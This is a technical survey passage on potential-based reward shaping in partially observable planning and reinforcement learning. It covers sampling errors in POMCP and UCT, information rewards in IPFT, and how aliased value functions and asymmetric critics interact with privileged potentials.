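*POrTAL* (2025) identifies sparse rewards as a weakness of POMCP. If only the goal gives a reward, most early rollouts return the same number, so the planner learns little from them. A potential can help by distinguishing a rollout that ends near the goal from one that ends far away.

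Sorg and colleagues identify three sources of error in sampling planners besides the short horizon. One is noise, because an average over a few samples differs from the true expectation.

Taking a maximum over noisy estimates also biases the result upwards. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each leads to +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the planner draws two samples for each action and keeps the larger mean, its estimate is 0.375 on average. This bias can arise at every level of the tree.

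The third error, which Sorg and colleagues call search control bias, comes from early simulations that follow poor actions. UCT, the search algorithm for fully observed problems on which POMCP is based, includes these simulations in its averages. If one of four actions at a node is worth 1 and the others 0, the node is worth 1, but its average after one trial of each action is 0.25. Even if the planner then chooses only the good action, it needs 26 more visits to raise the average to 0.9.

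### Errors above the leaf

In UCT, too, shaping with a state potential is equivalent to leaf evaluation, so it can affect the planner's choices only through leaf values. But even perfect leaf values don't show whether a low average higher in the tree comes from a bad action or from unlucky samples.

Sorg and colleagues' Theorem 1 states that general rewards can adjust returns in strictly more ways than state potentials, because general rewards can favour one of two paths that share the same start and end states. If one path passes beside a pit that early simulations tend to fall into because their actions are poorly chosen, penalising that path may improve the search.

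A history potential can do the same, but at a price. Let G_t be any extra reward at step t and define

φ(h_t) = γ^(−t) (G_0 + γG_1 + … + γ^(t−1) G_(t−1))

Then γφ(h_(t+1)) − φ(h_t) = G_t, so every extra reward has potential form if the potential can depend on the whole past. However, the leftover term γ^T φ(h_T) is the discounted sum of all the extra rewards, which generally doesn't vanish as T grows. With potentials this general, the infinite-horizon guarantee no longer holds.

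Sorg and colleagues tested the difference in random 5 × 5 mazes with eight pits. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, and both the goal and the pits sent the agent back to the start. They used gradient ascent to tune two kinds of reward for the planner. One was a table with an entry for every state, action and next state, and the other was a potential with an entry for every state. They also tested leaf values learned by an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and the exact optimal values V\*.

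The first planner, Sparse Sampling, tries every action at each node but samples only a few next states, two in this experiment. Moves failed with probability 0.2. Over 100 trials, the general rewards beat the leaf values at every depth from one to four and produced nearly optimal behaviour. With V\* at the leaves, the planner did better at depth one than at depth three. A deeper search reduces the harm from a poor potential when the planner is exact, but here each extra level also added sampling errors.

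The UCT experiment used 100 simulated trajectories per decision, with depths up to 15. Sorg and colleagues made all moves succeed, so that random outcomes couldn't account for the result. Over 50 trials, general rewards again came close to optimal behaviour at every depth. The tuned leaf values worked better at depth 5 than at depth 15, and at depth 5 they outperformed the optimal value function, V\*. V\* is therefore not always the best potential for a planner that samples.

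Sorg's doctoral thesis, *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), extends the comparison to the board game Othello, again with 100 trajectories. Both kinds of reward used the same 64 features, one for each square, but the general reward did not subtract the previous position's value. It had no advantage at a depth of 2 moves but a clear one at 16. At 32, the best general reward and the best leaf values did not differ significantly, perhaps because 100 trajectories were too few for such long simulations.

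Against an opponent that searched two moves deep, the 16-move agent with the general reward scored about 0.94 per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. A two-move agent with leaf values learned from self-play scored 0.88. These agents differ in both depth and reward, so the comparison at a depth of 16 is better evidence for general rewards.

All these experiments used fully observed tasks, and tuning the rewards took tens of thousands of steps or games. Sorg acknowledges that the thesis does not account for this tuning effort. A general reward also does not guarantee policy invariance, so one that compensates for a particular planner's mistakes may mislead a better planner.

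Other researchers change the search. *Partially Observable Reference Policy Programming* penalises each new policy for differing from the previous one, which makes the planner less likely to commit to an action whose value it overestimated by chance. Its bound on the loss depends on the average of the sampling errors over the iterations, whereas the usual bounds depend on the largest error. *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026) describes a search that chooses actions inside the tree uniformly at random, so early estimates can't influence which actions it samples later. It takes its leaf values from QMDP, an approximation that assumes the agent will know the hidden state after its next action.

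### Estimating certainty from a few particles

A planner can estimate an expected potential by averaging φ(s) over its particles. This estimate is unbiased even with a single particle, because the potential is linear in the belief.

A certainty potential is harder to estimate, because nodes that the planner has barely visited look the most certain. In the corridor with the noisy sign, a belief of 0.8 that the bottom exit gives the reward has a certainty of 0.278, on a scale where 1 means no uncertainty. A node with one particle puts all the probability on one exit, so its estimated certainty is 1. The estimate averages 0.68 with two independent particles and 0.45 with five.

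Thomas and colleagues warn that such errors make the search waste time on branches with overestimated rewards and neglect those with underestimated rewards. Their planner, ρ-POMCP(β), moves a small bag of extra particles through the tree with each simulated state. It weights each particle by the probability of the simulated observation, then adds the bag to those already stored at the node. They prove the values converge to near-optimal values if the reward is a continuous function of the belief.

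Continuous observations make the problem worse, because a planner almost never draws the same observation twice. *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces* (Benchetrit, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that one version of POMCP then visits each belief node only once. An entropy computed at such a node would give no information about the agent's real uncertainty.

A common remedy is progressive widening, which limits the number of branches at a node to kN^α after N visits, with k positive and α between 0 and 1. Once the node reaches the limit, the planner returns to existing branches, which then collect more particles. Benchetrit and colleagues prove a lower bound on visits for a class of selection rules. This bound ensures that the beliefs in their planner, ρPOMCPOW, improve with planning time.

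### The Information Particle Filter Tree

Fischer and Taş (2020), in *Information Particle Filter Tree*, applied shaping to continuous POMDPs. They started from PFT-DPW, a planner that moves a whole set of weighted particles through the tree instead of a single state. Their version, IPFT, adds a reward for information:

ρ(b,a,b′) = R(b,a) + λ ΔI(b,b′)

The weight λ sets the importance of information, which they measure by negative entropy, I(b). They tested two definitions of the gain:

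- The discounted gain is γI(b′) − I(b), which makes the extra reward potential-based with φ = λI.
- The undiscounted gain is I(b′) − I(b), which is common in active sensing but lacks the guarantee when γ is below 1.

The undiscounted form is a case of discount mismatch, which here adds λ(1−γ)I(b′) to every step's reward.

Particles don't directly give the entropy of a continuous distribution, which depends on a probability density. IPFT therefore places a small bell curve on each particle and adds the curves together to get an estimated density b̂. This method is called kernel density estimation. With particles s_i and weights w_i, the estimate of negative entropy is

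Î(b) = Σ_i w_i log b̂(s_i)

Evaluating the density at each of m particles involves all m curves, so computation time grows with m². In most experiments, 20 particles were enough.

Fischer and Taş tested IPFT on Light Dark, where an agent on a line has to stop at the origin. It gets a reward of 100 for stopping there, −100 for stopping elsewhere, and −1 for each move. The agent sees its position clearly only near a light at position 10, so it often has to move away from the goal to find out where it is. In the large-step version it can move by 1 or 10, and in the small-step version by 1 or 3. The continuous version adds noise to the moves and observations and accepts any stop within 1 of the origin. They also tested IPFT on Laser Tag, where the agent hunts a moving target in a grid with obstacles.

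The table gives mean rewards over 1,000 runs, without the information reward. Each planner had at most one second per step, and γ was 0.95. POMCPOW extends POMCP to continuous spaces.

| Task | IPFT, discounted | IPFT, undiscounted | PFT-DPW | POMCPOW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete Light Dark, large steps | 55.4 | 58.2 | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Discrete Light Dark, small steps | 27.8 | 34.8 | 33.9 | −2.6 |
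| Continuous Light Dark, large steps | 38.4 | 35.7 | −33.1 | −8.5 |
| Continuous Light Dark, small steps | 32.3 | 35.9 | −19.6 | −2.9 |
| Laser Tag | −8.9 | −9.0 | −12.0 | −9.9 |

In continuous Light Dark, both versions of IPFT usually solved the task and the other planners did not. In an example run, IPFT went straight to the light and then to the goal, while POMCPOW wandered back and forth. Fischer and Taş attribute the smaller gain in Laser Tag to the fact that searching for the target already provides information.

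The discrete results are less favourable to the guarantee. With small steps, discounted shaping scored 27.8, well below both the unshaped planner and the undiscounted form. The two forms differ here by 7.0, with a standard error below 1 for each mean, although Fischer and Taş call the difference small. Policy invariance concerns the optimal policy of an infinite task, which no planner in the table computes.

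Differential entropy, the continuous version of entropy, also has no natural zero point. Measuring positions in centimetres instead of metres lowers I by log 100, or about 4.6, for every belief. This shift is harmless if the task never ends or the potential is zero at the end. But Light Dark ends, and IPFT's published pseudocode has no step that sets the final potential to zero. Without that step, the change of units would raise the discounted shaping reward by about 13.8 for each extra step when λ = 60, while the penalty for a move is only 1. The undiscounted form avoids this problem because the shift cancels when one value of I is subtracted from the other.

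The comparison with PFT-DPW doesn't isolate the effect of shaping. PFT-DPW creates a particle set when it adds a node and reuses it on later visits, whereas IPFT generates new particles on every visit. Fischer and Taş say that IPFT's performance approaches that of PFT-DPW as λ goes to zero, which would make the information reward the main cause of the gap. Adding IPFT with λ = 0 to the table would have separated the effects of the two changes.

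They tested sensitivity to λ on continuous Light Dark with small steps, using the undiscounted gain and 20 particles. Performance changed little for λ between 60 and 120. Below that range the hint was too weak, and above it the agent put too much weight on information. Under exact infinite-horizon planning, the discounted form would preserve the optimal policy for any λ, but this experiment didn't test that form.

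With λ fixed at 60, IPFT worked well even with four particles. Its performance fell with more than 100 particles because the entropy calculations left less time for the search. *ReSPIRe* (2025), a paper on a planner for robots that search for and track targets, argues that such small particle sets are too inaccurate for many realistic tasks with high uncertainty.

*Simplified Belief-Dependent Reward MCTS Planning with Guaranteed Tree Consistency* (Sztyglic, Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2021) reduces computation by replacing many exact calculations with upper and lower bounds, and guarantees the same tree and solution as the full calculation. Benchetrit and colleagues update the entropy as each particle arrives instead of recomputing it, which reduces computation by orders of magnitude. They report that their planner, ρPOMCPOW, outperforms earlier planners in efficiency and solution quality.

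### When an estimated potential still cancels

An inaccurate potential can still cancel exactly, provided the simulation uses the same estimate for a belief when it enters and when it leaves. IPFT meets this requirement with the discounted gain, because it passes the same particle set on to the next step. If the estimate Î(b′) is too high by 0.5, the simulation gains an extra 0.5γλ on arrival and loses an extra 0.5λ one step later, which is worth the same after discounting.

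Along a simulation of d steps, the discounted information rewards therefore add up to

λ ( γ^d Î(b_d) − Î(b_0) )

All the entropy estimates between the two ends cancel, along with their errors, so a designer could compute only the estimate at the leaf and use the time saved for more simulations. This doesn't work with the undiscounted form, because its intermediate terms don't cancel.

The shortcut would also remove some noise. IPFT draws a new particle set at the root for each simulation, so Î(b_0) varies. For a bell-shaped belief and 20 particles, the standard deviation of Î(b_0) is roughly 0.16, and multiplying by λ = 60 raises it to more than 9. This noise doesn't favour any action on average, but it makes the actions harder to compare after only a few simulations.

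Fischer and Taş also argue that averaging the entropies of many small particle sets gives about the same result as one estimate from all the particles, but they assume that each set already yields a good density estimate. In the corridor example, averaging any number of two-particle estimates still gives 0.68 instead of 0.278. The average measures certainty badly, but it is a valid potential if the sampling procedure doesn't change, because it is then a fixed function of the history.

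Planners that accumulate particles at each node need more care, because the estimate changes during the search. Suppose a planner adds a shaping bonus for reaching a new node, based on a certainty of 1 estimated from a single particle. By the time it evaluates the actions that leave the node, the estimate has fallen to 0.278. If it subtracts the new estimate but keeps the old bonus, then with γ = 0.9 the branch retains an undeserved 0.9 × (1 − 0.278), or about 0.65.

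ρPOMCPOW reduces the influence of outdated estimates by computing each node's value from the latest estimates below it, a method it takes from Thomas and colleagues. For a shaping reward, even this is not enough if the planner refreshes only the branch it has just visited. The potential of a belief appears in the rewards of all the branches that leave it, so each of them must use the new number. Applying the potential only at the leaves avoids this bookkeeping.

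### Potentials on sampled states

In *Towards Domain-independent Biases for Action Selection in Robotic Task-planning under Uncertainty*, Saborío and Hertzberg (2018) avoid belief estimates by applying the potential to the single state that POMCP simulates. Their potential counts how much of the goal a state already satisfies, multiplied by 10. In RockSample, the rover gains a point for collecting a good rock and loses one for collecting a bad rock or for being too uncertain about any rock.

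This potential can reflect uncertainty because POMCP's RockSample states include the probability that each rock is good, which the program updates after every sensor reading. The potential therefore depends on part of the agent's history as well as on the hidden state.

On a 25 × 25 grid with 12 rocks, the method scored 7.35 with 128 simulations per move, while POMCP with random rollouts scored 5.713 with 2,048. Rollouts based on detailed hand-written rules did slightly better than both. The method uses the potential both as a reward and to guide the choice of actions in rollouts, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from shaping.

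Saborío and Hertzberg compute the shaping reward with a discount factor of 1. In their other test, a fully observed taxi task, the planner uses γ = 0.95, so the potentials don't cancel exactly. Picking up the passenger raises the potential by 2.5, and the mismatch adds a reward of 0.05 × 2.5 = 0.125 for every step with the passenger on board. This is harmless here because each move has a penalty of 1 and a correct delivery gives a reward of 20. A larger potential or free moves could give continued driving a positive net reward.

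If shaping uses the same discount factor as the planner, the potentials of intermediate states cancel within each POMCP simulation, because the simulation follows one sampled state from start to finish. The starting state's potential remains and varies between simulations, which adds noise but no lasting bias.

Newer planners such as ρPOMCPOW and *Partially Observable Reference Policy Programming* can continue a simulation at each node from a different particle drawn from those stored there. With a state potential, such a planner might add the potential of one state on arrival and subtract that of another on leaving. In cell 3 of the corridor, where the privileged potential is 1 or 0.81 depending on the rewarded exit, a simulation could gain 0.9 × 1 on arrival and lose only 0.81 on leaving. The errors average out if both particles come from the same distribution, but a node with few particles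 may not represent the belief well enough for that. The program can prevent the mismatch by subtracting the potential of the particle that arrived, even if the simulation continues from another.

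## When the value function cannot represent the potential

A planner that switches particles mid-simulation can add the potential of one hidden state on arrival and subtract that of another on leaving. A learner that bootstraps can make a similar error that never goes away. If its value function has one entry for several hidden states, it adds the potential of the state the agent reached but subtracts an average over all the states that share the entry. The shaping rewards still cancel along every real trajectory, so the ranking of policies by return is unchanged. But a one-step learner doesn't sum rewards over whole trajectories, and it can settle on a policy that is worse whether or not the return includes the shaping rewards.

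### Two actions and one shared value

An agent starts in state A and has two actions, L and R. L gives a reward of 1 and leads to hidden state x, while R gives no reward and leads to hidden state y. Both x and y produce the observation O, and the episode then ends without further reward. There is no discounting, and the return from L is higher by 1. The designer gives y a potential of 4 and every other state a potential of 0.

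With shaping, L yields a reward of 1 and then 0, for a total of 1. R yields 4 on entering y and −4 on leaving it, for a total of 0, so L is still better by 1.

One-step Q-learning scores an action by its immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next observation. It stores a single number for O, which settles at the average of the rewards that follow O. If a share p of the visits to O come from R, this average is −4p, so

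Q(A,L) = 1 − 4p and Q(A,R) = 4 − 4p

The learner ranks R above L by 3, whatever p is:

| Share of visits that come from R | Value of O | Score of L | Score of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.2 | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| 50% | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| 95% | −3.8 | −2.8 | 0.2 |

More data doesn't help. In the last row, the agent mostly chooses R and estimates its value almost correctly. The large error is in the score of L, and trying L again doesn't correct it, because the target for L includes the low value of O.

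Without shaping, no reward follows O, so the shared value of 0 is exact and the learner picks L. Aliasing x and y is harmless in this task until the potential gives them different shaped values. With shaping, the ranking is wrong whenever φ(y) exceeds φ(x) by more than 1.

A potential that depends only on O does not cause this error. If φ(O) is 4, both actions gain 4 on arrival, the value of O is exactly −4, and the scores are 1 and 0. A value function that takes the last action as an input also avoids the error, because it stores 0 for O after L and −4 for O after R. The subgoal counts of Okudo and Yamada could cause the same error in a Q-table with one row per position.

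A hidden-state potential can also correct an aliasing error. Suppose ending the episode from y gives a reward of 4, so that R is worth 4 and L is still worth 1. The unshaped learner fails because it adds the same value of O to both actions and ranks L above R by 1. With φ(y) = 4, the final shaped reward from y is 4 − 4 = 0. The shared value of O is then 0, and the learner gets the correct scores of 1 for L and 4 for R. The potential that caused the failure in the first task helps here because it matches a difference in value that the learner cannot observe.

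### The error in linear policy evaluation

The formula in this part is derived from the standard equations for linear value functions and is not a published theorem. It concerns policy evaluation, in which the learner estimates the values of a fixed policy.

Let a situation include everything that determines what happens next: the hidden state, the policy's memory and, for action values, the chosen action. Let r be the expected reward in each situation. The transition operator P averages a function over the situations that can come next. A linear value function is a weighted sum of features, which may depend on only part of the situation. The projection Π replaces any function with the closest one the features can represent, weighting each situation's squared error by how often that situation occurs in the data. With one feature per observation, Π averages the function over the situations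 that share an observation.

One-step bootstrapping can only come to rest at a function V that satisfies

V = Π(r + γPV)

V equals the true value function if the features can represent it, and otherwise it is an approximation with errors of its own. Shaping changes the expected reward to r + γPφ − φ, so the shaped fixed point W satisfies

W = Π(r + γPφ − φ + γPW)

If the features could represent φ, W should be V − φ. They may only be able to represent Πφ, so write W = V − Πφ + e, where e is whatever error remains. Substituting this into the second equation and subtracting the first gives

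e = γΠP(φ − Πφ) + γΠPe

and therefore

e = (I − γΠP)^(−1) γΠP(φ − Πφ)

The error comes only from φ − Πφ, the part of the potential that the features cannot express. In the example with p = 0.5, Πφ assigns 2 to both x and y, so φ − Πφ is −2 at x and +2 at y. One step earlier, this gives an error of −2 for L and +2 for R. Nothing leads back to A, so the inverse adds no further error. The scores are 1 − 2 = −1 for L and 0 + 2 = 2 for R, as in the table.

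*Loss Dynamics of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* (Bordelon, Masset and colleagues, 2023) studies the case where the error is zero. It assumes that the potential is a linear function of the features, so shaping only shifts the target weights by the weights of the potential.

A potential that the value function can't represent does not always cause an error, because the formula applies ΠP to φ − Πφ, and the result can be zero. Suppose the value function has a separate entry for every history. It can't represent a potential φ(s) over hidden states, but Πφ is the average potential given the history, so φ − Πφ averages to zero after any history and action, and the error e is zero. The error is also zero when the value function has a separate entry for every exact belief. Privileged potentials cause errors when the memory is lossy, so that the way the agent reached an observation still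 gives information about the hidden state. In the example, the last action reveals the hidden state completely, and the learner discards that action.

The derivation also explains why the potential fixed the problem in the second task. If the approximator cannot represent the true value function either, the shaped learner's distance from the best approximation depends on the part of the difference between the true value and φ that the approximator cannot represent. A potential that resembles the true value shrinks this part, and an unrelated potential usually enlarges it. Multiplying the potential by ten multiplies e by ten, so a large potential of the wrong shape is especially risky.

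### When the inverse exists

The inverse exists unless γΠP leaves some nonzero function unchanged. If the data come from the policy being evaluated, with states in their long-run proportions, neither P nor Π can increase a function's root-mean-square size. If γ is also below 1, γΠP shrinks every nonzero function, so the inverse exists. It also exists for γ = 1 if every episode is certain to end and each state is weighted by its expected number of visits, as in the example.

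In the discounted case there is a simple bound. The error e is representable and φ − Πφ is perpendicular to everything representable, so their squared sizes add, and the equation for e gives

‖e‖ ≤ γ / √(1 − γ²) × ‖φ − Πφ‖

The factor is about 2.1 for γ = 0.9 and 7.0 for γ = 0.99. It limits the average error across situations, so the error in a rarely visited situation may be much larger.

With off-policy data, the inverse may not exist. Suppose one situation has a feature value of 1 and always leads to another with a feature value of 2, and the learner updates only the first. If the weight is w, the first situation's estimated value is also w, and each update moves it towards r + 2γw, where r is the reward. There is no fixed point at γ = 0.5 unless r is zero. Above 0.5 a fixed point exists, but each update moves the weight further from it, so the learner never reaches the solution given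 by the formula.

With a fixed policy, the shaping reward changes the constant r in the update but not the factor that multiplies w, so a potential can neither cause this kind of divergence nor stop it.

### From policy evaluation to greedy control

One part of the result carries over to Q-learning in full. If the features can represent φ exactly, each shaped update uses the error

r + γφ(s′) − φ(s) + γ max(Q(s′,a′) − φ(s′)) − (Q(s,a) − φ(s))

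The potentials cancel, which leaves r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a), the error of the unshaped learner. A shaped learner whose initial weights are shifted by the weights that represent −φ therefore makes the same updates and choices as an unshaped one throughout training, if it chooses actions by comparing their values. Murphy cites a 2003 proof of the tabular version, in which shaping is equivalent to starting the value function at φ. The cancellation extends this equivalence to linear features, but some additions to the algorithm break it. For instance, weight decay pulls both learners' weights towards zero, which corresponds to a different unshaped value function in each.

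*Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) measures how easily an agent finds a better policy when it usually takes the action it estimates to be best and sometimes takes a random one. In the tabular setting, this measure depends on the rewards only through the returns of policies, so shaping leaves it unchanged. The paper attributes the practical benefits of shaping to optimistic or pessimistic initial values. This explanation is not sufficient when the value function can't represent the potential. In the two-action example, the learner settles on R whatever its initial values are.

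The formula for e does not apply to greedy control. In Q-learning, the policy depends on the estimates, so an error in them changes both P and the frequencies used to define Π, and the maximum makes the equation nonlinear. With general features, Q-learning may have several fixed points or none. In the example, the formula still gives the same ranking of actions as the learner, because the agent has no choice to make at O. The error in each score depends on p, but the error for R is always 4 higher than for L.

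Even for a fixed policy, the size of e is a poor guide to the quality of the greedy choice. An error of 10 does not change the greedy choice if it is the same for all actions in an observation, but an error of 0.1 can change it when the best two actions have nearly equal values.

A neural network's features change during training, so there is no fixed Π. Bordelon and colleagues note that theories with fixed features can describe networks only in a "lazy" regime, where the features hardly change. A network may fail to represent the potential for two reasons. If x and y give the network identical inputs, it must give them identical values, however large it is and however long it trains. If the inputs differ but the potential has sharp jumps or depends on details the network has not yet learned to extract, a larger network or more training may remove the error. The linear formula gives a rough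 idea of what to expect from each kind of error, but not its size.

### Longer returns

A learner can reduce the error by adding up more real rewards before it bootstraps. The λ-return, which many deep learning programs use, averages returns of different lengths, and a λ closer to 1 gives the longer ones more weight. The table shows L's score minus R's score in the first task, where the correct difference is 1.

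| Learner | Score of L minus score of R |
|---|---|
| One-step, current observation only | −3 |
| λ-return with λ = 0.5 | −1 |
| λ-return with λ = 0.95 | 0.8 |
| Two-step or full return | 1 |
| One-step, remembers the last action | 1 |
| One-step, given the hidden state | 1 |

The difference is 4λ − 3 for any λ, so the learner chooses correctly when λ is above 0.75. This threshold depends on the potential. If φ(y) were 40, λ would have to exceed 0.975.

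For n-step returns, the same derivation holds with γ^n P^n in place of γP, because the intermediate potentials cancel. The factor in the bound becomes γ^n / √(1 − γ^(2n)). With γ = 0.99, it falls from 7.0 for one step to 2.1 for ten and 0.39 for a hundred. Ten-step returns are therefore a clear improvement, but they don't eliminate the problem when the discount factor is high.

A policy gradient method that uses full returns does not have this problem. Like the state potentials that Canonaco and colleagues analysed, the potential acts as a baseline and does not change the average update, even if it depends on a state hidden from the policy. A hidden potential may make individual updates noisier, because the learner cannot separate its contribution from the rest of the return.

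Many policy gradient methods also train a critic, a value function that helps judge the actions of the policy, or actor. When the critic serves as a baseline for the full return, even a very inaccurate one does not bias the update, as long as it doesn't depend on the action. But when the critic's estimate replaces later rewards in the return, its errors can bias the update. In the example, a one-step actor-critic method whose critic sees only O pushes the policy towards R.

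### Critics with memory

A recurrent critic that takes in the whole history can in principle distinguish O after L from O after R, but it does so only if it learns during training to retain which one came before O.

In some programs, the critic reuses the actor's memory. In the two-action task, the actor makes no decisions after its first move, so its training doesn't encourage the memory to store which action it took. A critic that relies on this memory alone may then have the same single value for O as a critic without memory. Training a separate memory for the critic to predict shaped returns does encourage it to store the action, because the next reward is 0 after one action and −4 after the other. A privileged potential can therefore make the critic need to remember information that the original task did not require.

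*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) analyses the general problem for an agent that updates a memory z after each action and observation. Aliasing occurs when the same memory can correspond to different beliefs. The fixed point of a bootstrapped value function over z then generally differs from the true value function, even without shaping. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that this happens because, after each step, the learner replaces the actual distribution of the hidden state with the average distribution for that memory. In the example, R always leads to y, but the learner values O as if the agent might have arrived in x.

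For linear critics, Lambrechts and colleagues bound the estimation error by a sum that includes a term for aliasing. This term adds up the future differences between the belief given the full history and the belief given the memory. Bootstrapping after more steps shrinks the term but doesn't eliminate it, even though the difference between the fixed point and the true value does vanish as the number of steps grows. Their analysis assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so a designer would have to rescale shaped rewards to apply it, and a large potential would loosen the bound in the task's original units.

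### Critics that see the hidden state

The deployed agent uses only the actor, so the critic can use information that is available only during training. Methods with such a critic are called asymmetric. A critic with access to the hidden state has separate values for x and y, and in the example it ranks the actions correctly after one step of bootstrapping.

A critic that sees only the hidden state has a different weakness, though. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, object to such critics because a policy with memory can act differently in the same state. Suppose the bottom exit of the corridor gives the reward and the agent is in cell 2. If it is on its way to read the sign in cell 1, its position is worth 0.729. If it has already read the sign, the same position is worth 0.9. A function of the hidden state must assign the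 same value in both cases.

This weakness exists with or without shaping. If the potential is a function of the hidden state and the critic has a separate value for each state, φ − Πφ is zero. Shaping then adds no error, but it doesn't correct the errors the critic already makes.

Baisero and Amato propose a critic that takes both the state and the history. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (Louette, Sánchez Roncero et al., 2026) proves that the state and the actor's memory are enough input for the critic. The actor chooses its action from its memory, the action and the state determine the probabilities of the next state and observation, and the actor uses the observation to update its memory. The pair of state and memory is therefore Markov, even if the memory has lost most of the history. The argument also covers shaped rewards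 if the potential depends only on this pair. If the potential counts subgoals, the count must be added to the pair.

Lambrechts and colleagues show that the aliasing term disappears from their bound when the critic receives the state together with the memory. Their bound on the quality of the learned policy also improves. However, the algorithm has to use the critic's estimates to update a policy that does not receive the state, and the residual error in this step may be larger when the critic does receive it, even in the tabular case. The results also assume a fixed memory and linear functions, and they compare upper bounds, so they do not guarantee that giving the critic the state will speed up learning on a particular task.

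The critic may not need the whole state. Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, prove that a critic can use any state-dependent signal alongside the history without biasing the policy gradient. The theorem is about exact values. Learned values need more care, because the paper's Bellman equation for these critics fails if a signal contains information missing from both the next signal and the history. For example, the signal may reveal a coin toss only at the first step, while the reward for it comes later. A bootstrapped critic then undervalues the winning side and overvalues the losing side. These errors average out for any given history, so the average policy gradient is still correct, but they need not average out when a lossy memory replaces the history.

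The linear formula suggests a simple precaution: giving the critic the current value of the potential as an additional feature. The critic can then represent φ exactly, so e is zero and the critic converges to the same advantage estimates as it would without shaping. Any aliasing errors it already made would remain. In the first task, this feature is 0 in x and 4 in y, which gives the critic all the information it needs.

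Privileged critics and privileged potentials also have a close formal connection. Actor-critic methods often evaluate an action by r + γV(next) − V(current), which has the form of a shaped reward with the critic as its potential. If φ equals the current policy's true value as a function of state and memory, the average shaped reward for an action equals how much better that action is than the policy's average. A value function over the memory alone then learns the correct averages, because the shaped values it bootstraps from are zero on average. The true value is unknown at the start of training, and a potential that follows a learned critic changes over time.

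### What experiments say

The recent experiments mostly vary the critic's inputs and keep the reward the same, so they show whether privileged values help, but not directly whether the error e is large in practice.

Ebi and colleagues compared critics on twelve partially observable tasks with 20 runs each. In a pole-balancing task where the agent sees only positions, the critic limited to the history did not converge within two million steps, while both critics with privileged signals did clearly better. But the critic with the full state did poorly in a card-matching task, which Ebi and colleagues attribute to the state's many irrelevant features, and the critic limited to the history did best in a simple memory task.

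A controlled test used five state features. The agent could see the first two, but the reward depended almost entirely on the last two. Adding the last two to the critic's input raised the total return over training from about 106,000 to 123,000, while adding all three hidden features gave 119,000. The standard deviations over ten runs were about 16,000 to 18,000. The improvement over the ordinary critic is therefore suggestive, and the difference between adding two and three hidden features could easily be due to chance.

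Hu and colleagues worked with robots that have to look for objects or grasp them without seeing them. Their method, asymmetric advantage-weighted regression, trains a policy to imitate recorded actions and gives more weight to actions with a higher advantage, the amount by which an action beats the policy's average. The critic sees privileged information such as the object's position, and the policy doesn't. In a real task where the robot had to pick up an object using only its joint positions and the object's initial location, the results were:

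| Method | Grasped | Picked up |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 47% | 41% |
| Ordinary critic, recorded data only | 65% | 62% |
| Ordinary critic, with further practice | 71% | 55% |
| Privileged critic, recorded data only | 88% | 71% |
| Privileged critic, with further practice | 94% | 89% |

Bootstrapping errors may not account for all of this large improvement. The privileged critic also helped in a simulated task where the camera always showed the object clearly. Hu and colleagues suggest that the ordinary critic first had to learn to find the object in the image. In terms of the linear formula, the ordinary critic lacked a useful feature even though its input contained the information.

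The privileged critic also changes the training objective. The method weights an action by exp(A/β), where A is the action's advantage and β is a constant. Suppose β is 1 and A is +1 or −1 with equal probability, depending on the hidden state. An ordinary critic with exact values averages the advantages before exponentiating, which gives a weight of exp(0) = 1. The privileged critic averages the weights themselves, which gives 1.54. Hu and colleagues prove that the two objectives generally differ and argue for the privileged one, but in this example it gives more weight to the uncertain action than to one with a steady advantage of 0, although both have the same expected return. The stronger argument for the privileged critic is that it can bootstrap correctly.

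In another simulated task, they compared the method with distillation, in which an expert that sees the hidden state teaches a policy that doesn't. The expert went straight to the object, so the distilled policy learned to approach the centre of the workspace and missed objects in the corners. Its success rate levelled off at 80%, while the policy trained with the privileged critic learned to look around first and reached 100%. Copying a privileged expert can mislead even a learner with accurate value estimates, because the expert doesn't need to gather information. A privileged potential does not change the learner's goal as imitation does, and it can mislead only through how the learner estimates values.

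The closest published test of a privileged potential seems to be Louette and colleagues' experiment, in which a simulated drone has ten seconds to catch another. The pursuer sees only a camera image, and in one of the two arenas a wall with a gap can hide the evader. Part of the reward is the change in 3 × exp(−d/0.5), where d is the distance between the drones in metres, adjusted for the wall in the arena that has one. The program computes d from the simulator even when the evader is out of sight, so the potential depends on a hidden state. The policy doesn't receive the reward as an input, so the reward can't directly reveal the evader's position to it.

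The reward uses the undiscounted difference in potential, although the discount factor is 0.99 in the open arena and 0.999 in the other. This mismatch rewards the pursuer for staying close. Just outside the capture distance of 20 centimetres, it adds about 0.02 per step in the open arena, more than the time penalty of 0.004. Over an episode, the discounted total is less than 2, compared with 10 for a capture, so the mismatch probably doesn't change which behaviour is best.

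Louette and colleagues trained four critics with 20 runs each. The critic with the state and the actor's memory did at least as well as the one with its own recurrent memory in both arenas, and learned faster. The critic with only the state matched it in the open arena and was slightly worse in the arena with the wall. The policy trained with the fourth critic, which received the state, the current observation and the last action, crashed in almost every episode. They take this failure as evidence that the critic needs memory. But the critic with only the state also had no memory and received strictly less information, so it seems at least as likely that the fourth critic failed because its larger network was harder to train.

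All four critics received the hidden state as input and could in principle represent the potential, so the linear formula predicts no lasting error from shaping in any of them. Testing this prediction would also require a critic that does not receive the state, trained with and without the distance reward. If the error matters, the distance reward should harm that critic more when it bootstraps after one step than when it uses long returns, and adding the potential to its inputs should remove most of the difference.

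## Potentials built from learned features

A designer who can't write a good potential by hand can train a model to provide one, often a neural network that keeps training alongside the agent. The potential of a state can then change between the agent's arrival and its departure. When it does, the shaping terms no longer cancel when summed, even if the value function can represent every version of the potential perfectly.

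### How the computer learns a potential

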